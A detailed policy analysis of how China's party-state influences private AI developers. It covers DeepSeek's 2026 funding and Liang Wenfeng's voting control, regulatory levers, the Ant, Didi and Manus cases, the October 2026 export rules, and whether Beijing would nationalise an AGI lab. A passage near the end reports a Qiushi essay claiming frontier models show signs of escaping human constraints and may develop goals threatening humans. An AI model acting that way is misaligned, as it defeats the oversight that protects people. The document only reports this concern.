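DeepSeek's second round was twice as large as its first, bringing in about 105.5 billion yuan by October 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the valuation at 615.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). These investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed investment banks.

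These investors again accepted a structure that gave them no votes, as 郭 reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). Thirty-one of them became limited partners in a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. China Mobile's investment arm owns 7.65 percent of the partnership, which gives it an indirect stake of 1.3 percent in DeepSeek. Boyu Capital, a private-equity firm, has just under 0.6 percent by the same calculation.

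Liang owns 99 percent of the general partner, a consulting company called Hangzhou Chengce, which holds 0.0001 percent of the partnership's capital. Chengce also manages the first-round partnership, according to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026). IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that the new shares reduced Liang's own stake to 67.42 percent. Through this stake and the two partnerships, he directs roughly 92 percent of the votes.

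The AI fund reportedly invested another 1 billion yuan in this round. It is not among the thirty-one partners, and company records suggest that it bought shares in DeepSeek directly, as it had before. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, but the partnership subscribed only 3,438,974, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The remaining 32,237 yuan is 0.16 percent of the new total, which is the share that 1 billion yuan would buy at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The fund's first stake would have shrunk to 0.23 percent as DeepSeek issued new shares, so the fund would now own about 0.39 percent in total.

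State investors as a whole own more. Their 27 percent of the second round is worth about 28.5 billion yuan, or 4.6 percent of DeepSeek, and the first stake brings the total to about 4.9 percent, though more than nine-tenths of that carries no vote. The total is rough because some of these investors have private shareholders of their own, and some of the private funds in the round may have state money behind them. The state's interest was already larger than 0.28 percent in July, since 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) found that several state-owned banks held indirect stakes in DeepSeek through a national environmental fund.

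### What the fund's vote can do

The fund's 0.39 percent of the votes cannot decide anything at DeepSeek. Chinese company law lets holders of two-thirds of the votes rewrite a company's charter, merge it or dissolve it, and Liang's own shares just meet that threshold. A shareholder needs a tenth of the votes to demand a special meeting, so the fund cannot demand one.

The fund can attend shareholder meetings, read the minutes and accounts, and ask a court to strike down an improper resolution. It could use these rights to learn, for example, how much DeepSeek spent on computing, but not how a model was trained or what it could do. The fund may have negotiated further rights in private, but none of the reports on either round mentions a board seat or a veto that would turn so small a stake into a golden share.

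The exemption from Liang's partnership could be a sign of political influence, since Tencent paid ten times as much and did not get one, but it could also have been a technicality. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reported that another state investor missed the second round because its own requirements ruled out joining such a structure, and DeepSeek went ahead without it. Most investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate, and DeepSeek vetted the people behind the funds and rejected at least one. DeepSeek was in a strong bargaining position for a company supposedly at the state's mercy, but bargaining over shares is a commercial matter and gives little evidence of what would happen if officials gave an order.

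The fund has never published a list of its investments, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). On 19 October 2026 an official of the industry ministry, which set up the fund with the finance ministry, said only that the fund had backed a batch of good projects. The investment amounts that are public come from company registers, press reports and the companies it invests in. They add up to about 5.4 billion yuan of the fund's 60 billion.

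One of the gaps is how much of Moonshot the fund bought. 战投观察 reports that the fund led a funding round of more than $3.5 billion, and Caixin gives the valuation as $35 billion, so the investors together bought about a tenth of the company. The state's 18.1 percent may therefore already be out of date.

### Why the state invests

In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, the law professor Angela Zhang (2026) sees the investments as a way to coordinate an ecosystem. In her account, Beijing runs its technology sector much as a company runs a digital platform, attracting firms with subsidies, regulating how they deal with each other and restricting their exit. Alibaba has paid for some of its stakes in AI startups partly with credits for its cloud service, which ties the startups to Alibaba. The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek would similarly help the country's chip industry,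 because a popular model that runs well on Huawei's chips creates demand for them.

The investor list for the second round fits this reading quite well, with two telecoms operators and several chip companies on it. But DeepSeek looked for investors who could be useful to its business, so the list may reflect Liang's plans as much as the state's. The fund's vote also came too late to have brought DeepSeek and Huawei together. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models, which it had reportedly adapted to Huawei's chips, in April 2026, and the fund's stake reached the register in July. DeepSeek doubled the target for its second round partly because Nvidia servers had become so expensive. The price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the fundraising. Some of the state's money is therefore likely to be spent on the American chips that the policy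 is meant to replace.

A plainer explanation is that state investors replaced the investors who left. American rules now restrict investment in Chinese AI, and private Chinese investors have become more cautious. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites data showing that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. This increase doesn't show that the state spent more, since its share would also rise if other investors withdrew. The state was also already the dominant investor in 2021.

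This explanation accounts for much of the state investment in startups that depend on ordinary Chinese funds. Most of the money available to them is state money, so it is hard to avoid, and a city government that owns 1 percent of Moonshot is more plausibly seeking a return than a say in its research. The explanation fits DeepSeek less well, because investors wanted more of the company than Liang would sell, and he could have filled the second round without China Mobile.

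State investors paid more than 27 billion yuan for DeepSeek shares that Liang votes, which would be an odd way to seek control. The stakes could still be a first step towards it, since state investors went from 2 percent of one funding round to 27 percent of the next within months, and the AI fund bought twice. DeepSeek reportedly plans to apply for a stock-market listing in Shanghai by the end of 2026 and to list in 2027. State funds could then buy voting shares from anyone willing to sell, but they would remain a small minority unless Liang sold as well.

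The evidence so far fits coordination and ordinary investment better than a gradual state takeover, at least through shares. Liang's control of DeepSeek protects it from its investors but may not protect it from officials. Because he lives in China and controls the general partner of both partnerships, the state could gain the company's votes with his cooperation alone, without buying out Tencent, CATL and dozens of other investors.

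## How the party-state controls companies it does not own

Officials who hold no voting rights in a company can still put a representative inside it, decide what it may release and which chips it may buy, and stop its staff from leaving the country. The table lists seven such instruments, the legal basis for each and the rights each affects.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Who uses it | Rights it reaches |
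|---|---|---|---|
| Party committees | Company Law, article 18, and the Party's constitution | Local Party bodies, through members on the staff | None directly, but some influence on residual control |
| Golden shares | The CAC's 2017 rules on internet news, and a contract with each company | Mainly a fund linked to the CAC | Votes and part of residual control, usually in one subsidiary |
| Model registration | Generative AI measures of 2023, article 17 | The CAC and its provincial offices | Release authority for the Chinese public |
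| Duty to assist intelligence work | National Intelligence Law of 2017, articles 7 and 14 | State security, police and military intelligence agencies | Potentially custody |
| Allocation of computing power | Investment approvals, procurement rules and informal orders | NDRC, CAC and local governments | Custody of the computers |
| Travel limits | Exit and Entry Administration Law, article 12 | Border police, at other agencies' request | Residual control, through pressure on staff |
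| Detention and investigation | Criminal Procedure Law and Supervision Law | Police and the anti-corruption authorities | Any right the detained person holds |

### Representatives inside the company

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members. The Party committee in a state enterprise discusses and decides major matters, while in a private company it has vaguer duties, such as promoting Party policy and overseeing compliance with the law. The Company Law requires the private company to support the committee's activities, but does not oblige the board to consult the committee.

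ByteDance expanded its Party work after the broadcasting regulator ordered it on 10 April 2018 to close Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app, for vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly the next day and promised to strengthen Party work, give the editor-in-chief more authority and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The threat to the business came from the regulator, and Party work was part of how the company complied. Members of a company's Party committee are also employees, who have their own reasons to want the company to do well.

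Golden shares give the state a seat on the board. In April 2021 a company linked to the CAC's investment fund bought 1 percent of the ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. It received one of three board seats and gave it to Wu Shugang, an official with a background at the CAC. The Financial Times later reported that the agreement gave him a say in the subsidiary's strategy, investments and top appointments, and in who oversaw its content. In January 2023 a company linked to the same fund took 1 percent of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba media subsidiary, and also appointed a director.

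The state's 1% stake in the ByteDance subsidiary gave it a third of the board seats. But both stakes are in media businesses, and neither is known to give the state a say in the parent company's AI research. The same contract with an AI model developer would be far more intrusive.

### Control over models and computing power

A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public submits a safety assessment to the CAC's provincial office, which can test the model before the national office decides. Under a technical standard of February 2024, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to copyright infringement. On a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent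 of those it should answer.

Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, once it had clearance. Approval can also depend on matters outside the standard. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the trade dispute with Washington had led the Cyberspace Administration of China to hold up AI services that Apple had developed with Alibaba for Chinese iPhones.

Registration would do little to control AGI inside a laboratory. The 2023 measures exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it for its own research without registering it.

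The National Intelligence Law could apply to such a model. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. In 2018 the law firm Zhong Lun wrote in an opinion for Huawei that the law did not authorise the agencies to make companies plant back doors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, who later co-wrote the study of Huawei's ownership, replied that the wording mattered little, because a Chinese company had no realistic way to refuse.

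Requests under this law are secret, and no documented request concerns an AI developer's weights. If an agency obtained a copy of the weights, it would have the model without any change to the company's shareholders, managers or public releases.

The state's influence over computing hardware is more visible. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips. Both orders steered companies towards domestic chips, and neither told a developer what to train. But an agency that can block a chip purchase can also attach other conditions to its approval. The large platforms are less vulnerable to this than the startups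 because they already own many data centres.

### Pressure on people

The exit law lets border police stop a citizen from leaving if a central government department judges that the departure could endanger national security or interests. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) cites further reporting that China has since expanded travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. The curbs protect knowledge that export rules on files cannot, because an experienced researcher remembers much of a laboratory's method.

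Detention is the harshest instrument. Under the Supervision Law, the anti-corruption authorities can hold officials, and people suspected of bribing them, for months without access to a lawyer. Bao Fan, who had arranged many of China's largest technology mergers, disappeared in February 2023. His investment bank, China Renaissance, said that he was cooperating with an investigation. He resigned as chairman and chief executive a year later, and Chinese media reported his release in August 2025. The authorities never publicly explained the case, so it is weak evidence that they were trying to direct the technology industry. It does show that a founder can lose control of a company without selling any shares. Detaining Liang Wenfeng would have a greater effect on DeepSeek, because he controls the shareholder vote.

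### Ant Group

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps. In 2020 it also arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, controlled 53.46 percent of Ant's votes through a company that managed two partnerships. Liang controls DeepSeek through a similar structure.

Ant was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It planned to raise about $34 billion, more than any previous listing, at a valuation of over $300 billion. In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October, Ma accused regulators of stifling innovation and banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 2 November four financial regulators summoned him and Ant's two top executives.

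The same day, the central bank and the banking regulator published a draft rule that required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant had kept only about 2 percent of its 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans on its own books. If the rule had applied to all of them, Ant would have had to fund 510 billion yuan itself, up from about 34 billion. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, and Ant then halted the sale in Hong Kong.

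The speech, which many accounts treat as the cause of the response, more plausibly affected its timing and severity. Regulators had already issued rules for financial holding companies in September, and lending on this scale with so little capital would have worried a regulator anywhere.

In April 2021 Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision and to move its consumer lending into a separate, licensed company. A firm owned by the Hangzhou city government later took 10 percent of that lender. On 7 January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control. Ten people, including Ma, managers and a staff representative, would vote their shares independently, which left him with 6.2 percent of the votes. The Wall Street Journal had reported the previous July that regulators had not demanded this change but approved of it.

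Regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan in July 2023. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

Ma's majority of the votes therefore went to his colleagues, not the state. Ant said the change did not affect any shareholder's economic interest, although those interests were now worth much less. The state gained a minority stake in one subsidiary and much closer supervision of the whole group. Unlike Anbang, an insurer the state had seized in 2018, Ant kept its private owners and managers.

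### Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had suggested that Didi delay the listing and examine its data security first, according to The Wall Street Journal, but had not forbidden it. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove the Didi app. On 16 July officials from seven agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, moved into the company's offices.

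The review rules of 2020 covered purchases by operators of critical infrastructure and did not mention foreign listings. The CAC published a draft revision on 10 July 2021, when the review was already under way. Under the final version, in force from February 2022, any platform that holds data on more than a million users must pass a review before it lists abroad.

Didi announced in December 2021 that it would leave the New York exchange. It told shareholders that it could not complete the review and resume normal business while listed there. Shareholders approved the plan on 23 May 2022, and the shares last traded there on 10 June, more than 80 percent below their listing price. On 21 July the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan for illegally collecting and handling personal data, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Didi could register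 new users again from 16 January 2023.

For eighteen months, the CAC had something close to the power to approve or block the release of Didi's product. Existing users could still order cars, but nobody new could join. Didi's ownership barely changed. Foreign investors such as SoftBank and Uber still held their shares, which now traded only informally, and Cheng still ran the company. In September 2021, Bloomberg reported that the Beijing city government had proposed that state firms take control of Didi. Didi denied the report, and no takeover followed.

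Officials got their way in both cases, but only after long, expensive disputes that ordinary shareholders largely paid for. Officials could wait because a halted listing remains halted while the dispute continues.

### The controls of 2026

**Manus.** In spring 2025 Manus, a Chinese startup, launched an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. It moved to Singapore that June (Trivium China, *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*), and in December Meta bought it for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). In March the authorities barred co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving China (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition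 of Manus*).

On 27 April the NDRC prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it, in a decision one line long (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). It acted under measures, in force since 2021, that let it review foreign investments for security risks. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the NDRC had never before used these measures to reverse a completed deal. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, writes that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI. In August Manus announced that its arrangement with Meta was over and that it was independent again, the magazine 南风窗 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

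Beijing had leverage over Manus's two founders, although it had little formal power over a Singapore company with an American owner. That owner, Meta, also had its own reasons to comply, since advertisers in China brought it about $18 billion of revenue in 2024. The state vetoed the change of ownership without taking shares in Manus, which left the company private. But the state could not erase what Meta's engineers had learned before the veto.

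Regulators reportedly told AI developers to get approval before accepting American capital. In June the government issued rules on overseas investment that tighten control of deals involving Chinese technology and data. The rules took effect on 1 July. 南风窗 interprets them as a response to how Manus left China, because they cover the movement of people and shares.

On 8 July The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission attended the talks, which covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones. One source said that officials had also raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI startups and of treating leaks of AI technology as a national-security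 offence. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relays a later report that the talks also covered training data and chip designs.

Some Chinese legal experts wanted to go further. At a roundtable in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they proposed three tiers of regulation for open-source AI. Developers would file basic tools with the authorities, and more advanced technology would need a security review. The government would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to use within China, which would give it full authority over the release of the models closest to AGI.

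The October rules are milder. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published them in Announcement 48 of 16 October. The duty to register exports took effect that day, but the list of controlled technologies is only a draft.

A company must now register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets the technology's owner or controller become a foreign entity. The ministry can add further cases by notice. The company must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The announcement describes no procedure for refusing a registration, so the ministry gains information and time but no formal veto.

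The draft list would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require companies to get a licence to export the other 26.

The draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests: at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or a place in the world's top ten for capability. By 南风窗's count, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies through its ranking. The draft does not specify which rankings count, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

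The first two tests can give very different results. A common estimate of training computation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its *C* was therefore about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a thirtieth of the limit, although its total weights came to a third of the 2 trillion. For a design of this kind, the weight limit would apply long before the computing limit.

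The outright export bans depend on what data a system was trained on and what it is used for. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists bans on models trained on the state's most sensitive data and on agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A developer that accepted such data from the government would lose the right to export the resulting model, whatever its size. The draft also bans technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts technology for finding software flaws. A general system good enough at hacking might fall under either rule, giving officials grounds to stop its release.

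Ordinary commercial use would remain unrestricted. Xinhua (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reports the commerce ministry's explanation that foreigners may use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the technology stays in China. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but the company would receive an automatic licence if it used its own overseas cloud. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this would let developers expand abroad while Beijing monitored transfers of the technology. The arrangement would also keep the weights within officials' reach.

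The draft is most lenient on open-weight releases. It does not cover technology that is already public, and a new open-source release would get an automatic licence, which lets the export go ahead more or less as soon as the company declares it. Because the company must still make that declaration, the ministry would learn of a release before anyone could download the weights. The ministry could later withdraw the automatic licence without having to build a new system.

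**The first registrations.** DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account belonging to the state broadcaster. It was trying to calm fears of an export ban, so it had reason to stress how smoothly the process went.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
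| Order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus | 27 April | Carried out by August |
| Approval before accepting American capital | Before the July talks | Reported instruction; officials were still discussing limits on funders in July |
| Rules on overseas investment | 1 July | In force |
| Limits on foreign access to top models | Talks in June and July | Discussed; the October draft is narrower |
| Registration before export | 16 October | In force until the revised catalogue takes effect |
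| Additions to the export catalogue | 16 October | Proposed; comments closed on 15 November |

### Swings between laxity and crackdown

Angela Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) offers an explanation for the sudden changes. Top leaders set broad goals and leave the details to agencies, which know more than the leaders do but less than the companies. While the leaders want growth, agencies have little reason to obstruct a successful firm, and the firm lobbies them to stay lenient. Problems build up until a scandal or crisis gets the leaders' attention. The agencies then compete to show their loyalty, and several punish the same industry at once. Investors panic and growth suffers, so the leaders halt the crackdown.

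Events from 2020 to 2022 fit this account well. Ant's lending had grown for years under light rules. After its planned listing collapsed, competition, data, financial and education regulators all acted against large private companies within months. On 16 March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He promised to finish the campaign against the platforms soon and to support the markets, and Hong Kong's index of technology shares rose 22 percent in a day.

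The theory explains a swing after the event better than it predicts one. Xi Jinping's views may have mattered more than the agencies' incentives, since he was promoting "common prosperity" and warning against the disorderly expansion of capital at the same time. Both explanations imply that a crackdown starts when the leaders take notice. For AI, Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the government has been lenient because it is also the industry's investor, supplier and customer. The October draft, with its long list of exemptions, is consistent with that. But a company that is treated leniently because it is useful and unthreatening has little assurance that this would continue after a breakthrough.

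### Limits of the levers

No single agency directs an AI developer. The law firm Han Kun (2026) explains in *AI 企业出海（三）* that technology exports alone come under two parallel sets of rules, one based on the catalogue and the other on the Export Control Law. In the Manus case, MOFCOM opened the inquiry and the NDRC ended it. Such overlaps let a company appeal to several officials in quiet times, but also give it several to fear in a crackdown. Each agency can say no, but none routinely decides what a laboratory trains next, so their combined powers fall short of functional nationalisation.

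Local governments want successful companies in their territory. Before 2020, Ant made many of its loans through two small lenders in Chongqing. The city licensed and supervised them, although they lent nationwide and banks elsewhere bore most of the risk. A city that has subsidised or invested in an AI developer has reason to lobby Beijing on the developer's behalf, though being based in Hangzhou did not prevent the suspension of Ant's listing.

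Regulators also depend on the companies for knowledge. Yuyuan Tantian describes months of consultation in which officials kept adjusting the draft's technical limits as the industry advanced, and two lawyers who took part said the published version reflected many of the companies' requests. Under the registration rule, each exporter judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. Only the developer knows for certain how much computing a training run used. The companies are also unsure what the rules cover. EconoTimes relays a Reuters report that researchers at major laboratories want to know whether the rules apply to training or running a model on foreign-owned servers abroad, which several of the laboratories rely on for Nvidia chips.

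Yuyuan Tantian argues that outsiders can still judge the risks, because testing a model costs far less than training one. That is true of models the testers can use, but officials cannot test a model they have not heard of, and a laboratory's strongest system may exist for months before anyone outside knows about it. A Party secretary, state director or intelligence officer on the premises would be more useful for discovering such a system than any export form.

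The timing of official intervention matters most for open-weight models, because officials cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro nineteen days after registration began. Officials can still restrict the model's successor, question its developers or take its app offline in China.

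## Would Beijing take over a company that reached AGI?

The argument that China's leaders would take over the company has four premises.

1. They would recognise AGI in time to act.
2. They would find private control of it intolerable.
3. Their existing powers over private companies would not be enough.
4. They would gain more from a takeover than they lost in talent and speed.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, there would be about a 41 percent chance that all four were true (0.8<sup>4</sup>). But the premises are more likely to all be true than multiplying their probabilities would suggest, because they are not independent. Alarmed leaders would object more to private control and worry less about the downsides of ending it.

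The state's existing powers over the company are mainly a reason to doubt formal nationalisation, since leaders would want its shares only if they could not get what they needed without them. Officials could carry out functional nationalisation with the powers they already have, by using them constantly to direct the company instead of occasionally to stop it.

### Recognising AGI in time

AGI may have no clear arrival date, because models improve faster at some kinds of work than at others. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other's capabilities. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. Both were writing about rival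 states, but a government can also misjudge its own companies. China's leaders might overlook AGI for months, or take over a company whose model was impressive but fell short of AGI.

China's official tests for new chatbots would do little to reveal that a company had reached AGI, since they mostly concern what a chatbot will say to the public. In *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 podcast from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Aqib Zakaria doubted that regulators check models for hacking or biological capabilities. He argued that before any takeover, the company would have to tell officials that its new model was different, and they would have to believe it. His colleague Irene Zhang replied that the internet regulator was probably in close contact with the laboratories and would have some idea of what they had built. But through informal contact, officials mostly learn what a laboratory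 chooses to tell them. Lily Ottinger, who had visited several laboratories, found that researchers meant to make their models exactly as safe as the law required and to think no further about it.

Companies have reason to advertise a breakthrough because it attracts customers and capital. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told Elon Musk in June that by the end of the year China would match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington. A founder who expected to lose the company, however, would have reason to hide a breakthrough. Officials could ask outside experts, but Ottinger points out that those qualified to brief the government also have a stake in the AI race.

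China's security services follow frontier AI development. In a magazine article in September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI and named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the start of a new phase in cyberwarfare. But American companies had announced both models, so the article is not evidence that his ministry could detect an unannounced one in Hangzhou.

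An open-weight release leaves officials little time to review a model. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, which gave officials about ten days. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights, uses about 104 billion of them at a time, and ranked fourth among 189 models on one independent index. Moonshot released the weights, and Zakaria saw no sign that officials had looked at the model closely.

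Officials would therefore probably notice AGI if a company were selling it or preparing to publish it, but they could easily miss a laboratory that used it privately to speed up its own research. That may change. In DigiChina's collection of specialist comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicts more testing of models' capabilities before release.

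### Private control

In his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) encouraged countries to support open source and share AI technology. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for countries to keep refining measures against "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina that this was his first known reference to that risk for AI in particular. She finds it unclear whether he used the term as AI safety researchers do, to mean a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. On the economy, Xi credited both an efficient market and a well-functioning government, and he did not mention the ownership of AI companies.

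Near the end he quoted an old saying: "A man of wisdom adapts to changes; a man of knowledge acts by circumstances." Irene Zhang traced it to the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, the record of a debate at the Chinese court in 81 BC, and saw a parallel with AI. In her account, the salt and iron industries were largely private by then, and the government was working out how much to extract from them.

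Xi probably wasn't hinting at ownership when he quoted the line, since he had used it at the Boao Forum in 2013 to urge countries to drop outdated ideas. If he was, the hint would favour private business. The state had monopolised salt and iron more than thirty years before the debate, which was about whether to give the monopolies up. In the text, a minister argues that abolishing them would damage the late emperor's achievements, and the line Xi quoted is the reply of the Confucian scholars who wanted them abolished.

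The most alarming official text came four months later in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. He adds that the essay does not call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

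Qing Yuan's remedies are international cooperation, better monitoring and faster emergency response. The essay does not criticise private ownership, and Chen Yixin's article is similar. He put political security first among his six risks, but he was worried about hostile groups spreading fake videos and rumours, foreign spies, and careless users who sent sensitive data abroad. He wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling the risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). At the same time, the government was dismissing American appeals for a slowdown (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026).

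These texts make it clear that China's leaders would not accept AI outside the state's control, but not that they object to a private owner who obeys. Zakaria thinks the leadership sees AI as a normal technology like the internet, which a country can spread as widely as possible if it has good cybersecurity. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, agreed but thought this view might be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong".

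Past practice supports the premise better than the speeches do. In December 2006 SASAC, the state's shareholding agency, named seven industries that the state should keep under absolute control: arms, electricity, oil and petrochemicals, telecoms, coal, civil aviation and shipping. If leaders came to see AGI as basic infrastructure, like the power grid, they would have a precedent for owning it. But online payments also became basic infrastructure, and officials disciplined Ant without taking it over.

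AGI would give its owner power that a payments company never had, because it could do the work of analysts, hackers and military planners. Leaders might also worry about which of their rivals inside the Party was close to the founder. They would be very unlikely to let a private citizen control such a system independently, but they might well let a founder who followed their orders keep ownership of it.

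### Steering before seizure

The Cairo Review argues that China's leaders would steer an AI company long before they seized it. In this account, officials have so many ways to influence private firms that they have less need of formal ownership than their American counterparts. They can direct procurement, build computing centres, set standards and arrange partnerships with state enterprises, a structure that the Cairo Review calls a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry. Official policy also commits the state to supporting private business alongside the public sector, and a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed this. Five conditions might lead to harsher measures:

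- A laboratory becomes strategically indispensable and resists state guidance, especially on military, security or social matters.
- A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or widespread unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
- The United States or its allies cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
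- The state loses control of computing because leading laboratories rely on foreign data centres, cloud services or capital.

A Chinese company that built AGI first and cooperated with officials would not meet any of the five conditions just by succeeding. The condition about an American breakthrough covers nearly the opposite case, in which China has fallen behind.

Dependence on foreign computing is the closest to the present situation, because Moonshot and other laboratories have trained models on Nvidia chips abroad. So far, China's leaders have responded with export rules and have not taken the companies' shares. Washington is also restricting Chinese laboratories' access to computing abroad, which would move more of the work to Chinese data centres, where officials could intervene more easily.

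American policy could also push China's leaders towards state ownership. Zhou Li reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been pressing leading American AI companies to discuss placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. The Cairo Review warns that each government may see the other's growing involvement as preparation for military use. If Washington took stakes in American AI companies, officials in Beijing who wanted larger state holdings could more easily argue for them.

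The Cairo Review expects that, even in an emergency, Beijing would tighten licensing, require government access to models, allocate computing power and give companies direct instructions before expropriating any of them. It expects formal nationalisation only if a company is both essential and unmanageable.

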